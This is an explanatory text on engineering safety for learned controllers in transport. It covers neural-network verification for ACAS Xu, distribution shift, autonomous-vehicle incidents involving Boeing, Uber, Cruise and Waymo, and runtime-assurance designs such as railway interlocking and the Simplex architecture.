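Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of an early set of these networks. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. These networks select the answer with the lowest score, so the property limits how badly "clear of conflict" can score when there is little danger.

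The property only sets limits on the network's numerical inputs and outputs. A verifier, a program that checks such properties, searches for an input within the limits that produces a score above 1,500. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, the engineers can examine that specific encounter.

### Working through a network with two units

Each unit in these networks is either on, when it passes on its weighted sum, or off, when it outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the whole network reduces to simple linear equations. Consider a toy brake controller for the train from earlier, travelling at 40 m/s with d metres left before its stopping point:

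h₁ = max(0, 1500 − d)

h₂ = max(0, 1300 − d)

brake command = (h₁ − h₂) / 200

The command is 0 beyond 1,500 m and rises to 1, or full braking, at 1,300 m. Suppose the engineers want at least 0.8 whenever 1,323 m or less remains. The verifier looks for a distance between 0 and 1,323 m at which the command is below 0.8. Two units give four combinations of on and off:

- The first unit is off only at 1,500 m or more, which is outside the range. This rules out two combinations.
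- With both units on, d cancels out and the command is always 1.
- With the first on and the second off, d is between 1,300 and 1,323 m and the command is (1500 − d)/200. This is below 0.8 only if d is more than 1,340 m, which is again outside the range.

There is no exception, so the property holds at every distance in the range, including fractions of a metre that no tester would try. If the engineers require full braking from 1,323 m, as the written rule did, the last combination gives a counterexample, because the command at 1,310 m is only 0.95.

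An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, each of which can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids going through them all by delaying the choice between on and off. At first it treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers, and uses a standard method for linear equations to find values that satisfy all the other constraints. In the toy network it might find d = 1,000, h₁ = 140 and h₂ = 0, which gives a command of 0.7. But at that distance h₁ should be 500 and h₂ 300, and correcting them brings the command back to 1.

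Reluplex splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which settles whether many units are on or off without a split, as the 1,323 m limit did for the first unit above. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

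### What Reluplex found

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
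| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues proved each of the other four properties for a single network, in 5 to 50 hours. Their 171 checks across all ten properties produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and the other 5 ran out of time.

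The researchers judged the 35 failures of the second property harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn instruction "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers accepted this behaviour, so the property had been too strict. The failure after "weak left" was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the team planned to retrain the network. The earlier proofs for that network would not apply to the retrained version.

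### What verifiers can do now

Most of the leading verifiers now rely on bounds. In the toy network, for distances up to 1,323 m, the second unit's input lies between −23 and 1,300. A straight line from 0 at the low end to 1,300 at the high end is never below the unit's real output. Replacing h₂ with this line gives a lower bound of 0.885 on the brake command throughout the range, which proves the 0.8 property without separate cases. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into pieces and computes bounds for each, handling many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

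An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These include every check that Reluplex ran out of time on. The limit was 116 seconds per question, and about two seconds was often enough. One of the three programs, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its two developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

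The winning program, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the other networks:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition from a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
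| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, with questions chosen to include very hard ones | Not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is more than 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but the properties checked for it concerned small changes to particular pictures. In the object-recognition test, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

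Verifiers are software and can give wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner gave one. On one set of 200 questions about image networks, the program ACT reported 200 proofs, and the next best program reported 123. The set's designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. The competition therefore includes other questions whose answers are known in advance. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every program to supply a proof that others can check.

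Rounding can also make results unreliable, because computers store numbers to limited precision. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not fully guarantee Reluplex's answers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs on 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, while two other programs reported 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so on at least one question both a proof and a counterexample were scored as correct. This probably happened because the rules accept a counterexample if the network's output is within 0.0001 of breaking the property.

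### From single answers to whole journeys

Proving that a network's individual answers are correct does not prove that a whole flight is safe, because ACAS Xu gives new advice every second and each turn changes the situation that the next network has to deal with. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that there was still no proof that aircraft following the networks' advice could not collide. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) then showed, by searching backwards from dangerous positions, that they could. In part of one such encounter, the networks advise a weak right turn and then a strong one as the intruder keeps getting closer.

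This shows that a controller can pass sensible-looking checks on individual answers and still be unsafe over a whole encounter. The table also had near-collisions in simulation, so the result does not show that the networks are worse. One response is to put a separate safeguard around the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) tests this approach on open-source networks modelled on early ACAS prototypes.

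A proof about a whole journey requires equations for the vehicle's motion as well as a description of the network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verifiers on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a car whose cruise controller is a network with five layers of 20 units follows another car, which suddenly slows down. The verifier has to show that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

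The verifier takes all the permitted starting positions and speeds together and calculates a range that must contain every command the network could give. It uses this range to work out where the cars could be a tenth of a second later, and repeats these steps 50 times. Each range has to be slightly too wide to be sure of covering every possibility, and the excess builds up, so the verifier may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. Narrow starting conditions help to limit the excess. In the cruise-control problem, for example, the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 m/s.

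Another problem uses a system, related to ACAS Xu, that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system has nine networks of 100 units each, and the proof has to hold for every acceleration the pilot is allowed to choose. Sasaki and colleagues still regard reasoning about networks inside physical systems as a key challenge, and say verification does not yet work for the very large networks in many real applications.

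### Nobody can write down "pedestrian" in pixels

In the cruise-control problem, the distance to the car in front is given. A real car has to measure it with a camera or another sensor, and may need a second network to interpret the picture. It then becomes hard to specify what the verifier should prove. Engineers can set limits on the score for "clear of conflict" and on the distance to the intruder, because both are numbers. They cannot do the same for "do not hit a pedestrian" because, as with people on the railway track, nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train one. Faster verifiers do not solve this problem, because a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down.

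Researchers usually get around the problem by starting with a picture that a person has labelled and checking whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness scale. This can reveal weaknesses. The traffic-sign questions in the competition were of this type, and the winning program found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 and proved none. But a proof about one picture of a pedestrian covers only images that are almost identical to it. If she turns round or opens an umbrella, many pixels change by more than the permitted amount, and the proof no longer applies.

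A more ambitious approach is to prove properties of the controller using a simplified version of its input. The taxiing controller in the competition steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its developers attached a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A verification program can then treat the two networks as one network with four inputs, and check whether the steering command stays within set limits for every position in a range. Nine programs settled all 60 questions of this kind.

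These proofs cover every view that the second network can generate, which is much more than small changes to one picture. They don't cover other views, such as a taxiway with a fuel truck on it if the training images had none. A similar test in the competition used generated pictures of a vehicle ahead and checked whether a network's estimate of the vehicle's distance stayed close to the distance requested from the generator. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. In a counterexample, either the estimate or the picture could be wrong, so engineers would have to look at the image to find out which.

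Other researchers settle for a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives a forbidden answer. Two of the competition's programs can also use conformal prediction, which runs the network on sample inputs and uses the results to set a range that should contain a new output with a chosen probability. This works on larger networks and images than exact proof does, but it allows for rare exceptions, which may be fatal. The probability also depends on which situations the engineers expect and how often they expect them. If their samples include too few children running out from between parked cars, the calculated risk will be too low for a street where this happens often.

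## What happens when a controller meets a situation nobody designed for?

Tests and proofs cover situations that somebody recorded, simulated or wrote down, but new ones keep arising in transport. On 20 June 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, reached a fire scene behind heavy smoke, with no cones around it. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, a defect report required by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away. It reversed under a remote operator's guidance, and emergency crews then put out cones. Robotaxi engineers know about fires, smoke and missing cones, but they are much less likely to have tested all three together.

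### Why open networks keep producing new situations

The operator of a metro with platform doors controls almost everything that gets onto the track. Nobody has that control over a road, where contractors close lanes overnight, police officers wave traffic through red lights, and people start using new vehicles, such as electric scooters, that did not exist when engineers collected their data. Ordinary railways have level crossings and trespassers, and ships share the water with small boats that may carry no lights or radio.

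Testing can leave most kinds of unusual situation undiscovered. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million kinds, and that a car meets each one once in a billion miles on average. It would then meet an unusual situation about every 1,000 miles. In 10 million miles of testing it would meet about 10,000, nearly all of different kinds. Even if engineers corrected how the car handles every one of these, 99 per cent of the kinds would remain, and the car would still meet one of them about every 1,010 miles.

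Progress in practice should be faster than this, because a good repair usually covers related situations too. A car that has learned to avoid one kind of fallen ladder will probably avoid others. This ability to generalise is a major reason to use learned control, but it is also what engineers find hardest to predict.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. It can cause harm even when every situation is familiar. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 5 per cent at night. On test data that are 95 per cent daytime, it misses 0.345 per cent overall. If the operator then runs half its service at night, the figure rises to 2.55 per cent, more than seven times as high, although the model has not changed. The statistical guarantee described earlier does not apply here, because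 the test data no longer have the same mix of conditions as the service.

Inputs can also be entirely new, as when a car trained in Arizona is first driven in snow. A shift is hardest to notice when the scene looks familiar but the right response has changed. For example, a red light with a police officer waving traffic through looks like thousands of red lights where stopping was correct.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

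The road vehicle standard ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with danger from systems whose parts all work as designed. Its term for this is the safety of the intended functionality. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person on a marked crossing in daylight, for whom the car brakes | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera, which developers discovered in testing |
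| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float that the car would pass safely, though nobody has tried | Area 3: a fire scene behind smoke that nobody thought of |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They search for situations in area 3 through analysis, simulation and driving, and each one they find moves into area 2, where they can deal with it. Before release, they have to argue that the risk left in area 3 is acceptably low. They cannot measure that risk directly because they have not found the situations that cause it, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as how often testing still turns up something new.

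"Unknown" here describes a situation that the developers' analysis did not cover. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crossings, but a team can still fail to design for this.

### A false assumption and a bad extrapolation

A programmed controller typically fails in an unforeseen situation because it applies its rule where one of the rule's assumptions is false. The train's braking formula assumed a deceleration of 0.7 m/s². If wet leaves on the rails reduce this to 0.3 m/s², the program still works as written and commands braking 1,323 m before the stopping point. After the two-second delay, the train has 1,243 m left but needs 2,667 m to stop. It passes the stopping point at about 29 m/s, or 105 km/h.

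A learned controller extends the patterns in its examples to the new situation. This may work well, and the same network may brake earlier on leaves if its inputs contain some sign of them. But its output can also be badly wrong even when its confidence score is high.

A typical classifier can give a high confidence score to an object unlike any in its training examples because of how it calculates the score. The network computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into shares of 100 per cent, with each share proportional to e raised to the raw score. With three categories (vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian) and raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, "vehicle" gets 79 per cent. The three shares must add up to 100 per cent even if the object is a horse. In networks made of the simple units described earlier, raw scores also tend to grow as an input moves far away from the training examples.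 If they become 10, 0 and 0, "vehicle" gets 99.99 per cent. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that such networks give nearly certain answers for almost any input that is scaled up far enough. The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, which have a maximum brightness, but it shows that a confidence score does not measure how familiar an input is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers programmed every part of MCAS, the function behind the two 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward than on earlier models, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

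On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS, which was designed to lower the aircraft's nose when it was too high, pushed it down even though the nose was not too high. When the captain corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, more than 20 times in all, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea.

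Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing had let MCAS rely on one sensor because of wrong assumptions about pilots. The company expected a crew to recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so it rated an unwanted activation as "major" rather than catastrophic. It had not fully examined what would happen if MCAS acted repeatedly while the same false reading set off other alarms. A US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

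After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for stopping uncommanded movement of the tail stabilizer. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, again after a false reading from one sensor, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days.

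The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020 with a changed version of MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and it cannot move the tail too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself with a safety operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did:

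| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement, or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer round it |
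| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane, too late to steer round it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | A warning sounds and the car begins to slow gently |

Every time the software changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

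The gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds was a one-second delay that Uber had programmed before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision; otherwise it would sound a warning and slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 17 mph, if the brakes had responded instantly. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

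The delay, the discarded positions and the treatment of pedestrians were design decisions that engineers could have read. The changing classifications came from perception software, which was very probably learned, as such software usually is. The public findings do not explain why it failed to settle on one classification. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle may have been rare in the training data, but nobody has shown this. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

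Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions. When its engineers replayed the recorded sensor data, the revised system began braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

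Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, published its analysis in January 2024. The car had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the first driver hit her, and the software had no accurate record of where she was when the robotaxi struck her. It classed the collision as an impact on the side of the car. After such an impact the car was supposed to get out of traffic, so it began to pull over. One wheel was on top of the woman, and the wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds. The car stopped for good only because the software treated those inconsistent speeds as a fault in the vehicle. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of collision had happened, and would not have driven on without checking.

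Pulling over is often a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. Here, the decision to pull over relied on the false assumption that nobody was under the car. The published findings do not establish whether engineers wrote or trained each part of Cruise's collision detection, though the choice between staying put and pulling over looks like a programmed rule, and tracking people usually involves learning.

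Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. Without the change, Cruise estimated, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is rare enough that a test fleet could drive for years without having one.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. Waymo's cars began to break this rule more often in September 2025. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting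 for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and set off while the red lights were still flashing.

The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the problem that month, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. The board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

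Waymo left the space for the cause blank on the recall form. Developers commonly use learning to predict other road users' behaviour, so the new prediction method may well have been learned. The preference for not blocking a bus could be a written rule, part of a reward function, or something the planner learned from examples. Waymo's account shows that this preference caused no known trouble until another component changed.

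The incidents continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's first response was right, and a person's mistake led to the violation, although the software accepted an answer that its cameras might have contradicted. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

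Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. On 9 November NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

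The later incidents may not share the original cause, and the regulator wants to find out, among other things, whether they do. Waymo's repair could have worked as intended and still left other causes of the same violation.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks developed in a similar way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates for April to June. Most of the later dates come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

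| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
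| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends its freeway rides nationwide |
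| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In its June recall, Waymo again left the space for the cause blank, but it attributed the incursions to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are different faults. Recognising cones and signs is a perception task, for which Waymo uses learning. Weighing a construction zone against a fast car behind is a planning task, and a fault there could lie in a trained model, in a written rule or in the connection between them.

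The company addressed both possibilities by improving recognition and raising the priority of construction zones. It also made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in one, and changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures in advance and help a car that had entered one. Some of the Phoenix incidents might have been avoidable without a better driving model, since those closures were planned.

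By June, closed freeway lanes were plainly a known hazard, which ISO 21448 places in area 2. Waymo's cars still failed to handle them in the autumn. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo told Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that these were "largely isolated incidents". It reported no collisions or injuries from them, and by its own analysis its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

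Human drivers respond to a confusing row of cones in different ways, and most get it right. Cars that run the same software are likely to respond alike, so a gap in the design can send one after another into the same work site, whether or not the fault was learned. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, and three did on 5 November. The 737 MAX fleet also had this weakness.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, this one concerning police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars to address this on 6 November. It does not yet have a final remedy for the closed lanes.

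### Finding the gap and showing that a repair closes it

The deadliest of these failures came from a fully programmed controller. Learned components were probably involved in the road cases, but nobody has published evidence that learning itself caused the harm. In the Uber case, the clearest faults were human decisions. These cases are no reason to trust programmed controllers more than trained ones.

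The cases do differ in how someone could have found the gap beforehand. A reviewer reading the MCAS specification could see that the system used one sensor and ask what would happen if it failed, as the Boeing engineer did. A reviewer at Uber could have objected to the one-second delay, or asked where the software expected pedestrians to cross. Reading the classifier's weights would not have revealed that it would waver over a woman with a bicycle. To discover that, someone had to imagine or encounter the situation and run the software on it. Even a readable design has limits as a safeguard, since the question in the engineer's email had no effect on the aircraft Boeing delivered.

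Repairs differ in a similar way. Anyone who can read the revised MCAS rule can check that one wildly wrong sensor reading no longer triggers it at any altitude or speed. That check fully covers this fault but not every danger to the aircraft, since two sensors that were wrong by the same amount would still agree. Uber could likewise point to the changed code to show that the delay was gone, but its replay of the crash showed only that the new software handled that particular crossing.

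Developers cannot confirm by such an inspection that a learned component now recognises closed lanes. After retraining it, they have to infer from tests that it does better on closures they have not tried and no worse on everything else. Waymo's reports list 13 incursions between 11 April and 18 May, and 11 between 1 October and 9 November. The later incursions show that the June repair was incomplete. They do not prove that it achieved nothing, because the fleet had grown, the two recalls may not count incidents in quite the same way, and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly in either period.

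A company that cannot show that a repair is complete can still avoid the situation by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo had no full remedy when it reported in May 2026 that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. A letter from NHTSA confirms that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim measure. Waymo currently deals with closed freeway lanes by staying off freeways. Regulators did much the same when they grounded the 737 MAX. Checking that a car is not on the freeway does not require understanding a neural network, but the restriction also takes away the service, and it works only for situations that someone can foresee and describe.

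Potter reports that Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to freeways. A written rule could be expected to work in every case it covers, but the reliability of a system that depends on learned perception has to be measured by how often it responds correctly. The DMV has not publicly said what rate would be good enough.

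## Can fixed rules keep a learned controller within safe limits?

Engineers can limit where a car may go, as a freeway ban does, and they can also put simple limits on individual commands. The learned controller proposes a command, and a much simpler program, which people can read and check, allows or overrules it. The limits it enforces form a safety envelope. Railways have used a similar arrangement to guard against human mistakes since the nineteenth century.

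### Railway interlocking

When a signaller asks for a route through a junction, the interlocking first checks that the track is clear and that the route does not conflict with another train's. It then moves the points, the movable rails that send a train left or right, and locks them so that nobody can shift them under the train. The signal clears only after the points are locked, and it stays red if any check fails.

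Britain made interlocking compulsory on passenger lines in 1889. At that time, interlocking consisted of metal bars that blocked a signaller's levers. In the 1980s, British Rail and two signalling companies developed Solid State Interlocking, one of the earliest computerised versions. Engineers write rules for each site, and *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes software used on commercial British projects to check such rules by mathematical proof.

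In its report on the 2018 seminar, *Rail Engineer* proposed that railways treat AI as they treat signallers, since both can fail. If a learned program set routes, the interlocking would block every request that put trains on a collision course. The program's mistakes could still delay trains, but they would not cause head-on collisions.

The interlocking can do this because it needs few facts and gets them from simple equipment that doesn't have to recognise a train by its appearance. According to *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021), track circuits or axle counters show whether a train is on a particular stretch of line. A track circuit passes a small current through the rails, and a train's wheels divert it. Most faults, such as a dead battery, also interrupt the current, so they make the track look occupied and hold trains back.

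Interlocking has failed too. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left over from signalling work kept a signal from turning red behind a stationary train, and 35 people died.

Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, extended the idea from setting routes to driving. In their design, train protection equipment checks every command from the AI against the movement authority, the stretch of line the signalling has cleared for the train. The AI can only impose tighter limits, for instance by slowing down for an obstacle. But the signalling does not detect a person on the track, which is why the railway would want the AI. If the AI misses the person, the train carries on without breaking any limit.

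### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out a general version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It has an advanced controller that nobody has to prove safe, a simple backup that engineers can prove safe, and a monitor that switches between them. For the learned brake controller from earlier, it would work like this, ten times a second:

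1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor assumes the worst that the network could do before the next check, such as accelerating at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second.
3. If the backup could still stop the train in time after that, the network's command goes through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over and brakes fully.

In the worst case, a train moving at 40 m/s would speed up to 40.1 m/s and travel 4 m. The backup would then need 1,329 m to stop the train, including the brake delay and safety margin. The monitor therefore takes control when less than 1,333 m remains, only 10 m earlier than the hand-written rule.

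Engineers have to prove that the backup works in every situation where the monitor might switch to it, and that the monitor always switches early enough. The proof does not involve the network's 4,545 weights. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The proof still depends on the assumed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², so the Simplex train would fail on wet leaves just as the programmed one did.

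*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example on a small rover. A network trained by reinforcement learning drove the rover down a corridor, while a separate program, isolated from the network's part of the computer, monitored distances measured by lidar. As the rover approached an obstacle, this program limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program issued the stop command within 100 milliseconds.

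In another test, researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The speed limits slowed the rover whenever it came too close to a wall, and it finished the course without a collision.

Handing control back to the learned controller needs care, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable. After a full stop, the rover's network could resume control only once a person had acknowledged the stop.

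Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and *GURU* (2026) describes how it spread to flight control and spacecraft. ASTM International published a standard for its use in drones, F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. In the standard's terms, a safety monitor watches a "complex function", which may be learned, and can switch control to one of several recovery functions. An aircraft may need several because it might have to climb in one emergency and land in another, while a train may need only one, since it can brake to a stop.

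The US Air Force has used the same principle to protect pilots from their own mistakes. Since 2014, its F-16 fighters have carried a programmed system that continually calculates the path of an automatic pull-up and compares it with a stored terrain map. The system takes control only when it is almost too late to pull up, so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

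Runtime assurance could let manufacturers certify the complex function to a lower level, because the safety argument relies on the monitor and backups. EASA's 2024 position limits this benefit in Europe, since it does not allow developers to use a lower level for the learned part to get around the agency's restrictions.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield removes unsafe choices before the learned controller can act on them. Engineers write down a rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, and a program works out which actions in each state could lead to a violation. The controller can choose any other action. A railway interlocking restricts a signaller in much the same way. Shields work best when the number of distinct states is manageable, as at a junction with a few dozen sets of points.

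For quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its edge. Any command has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all.

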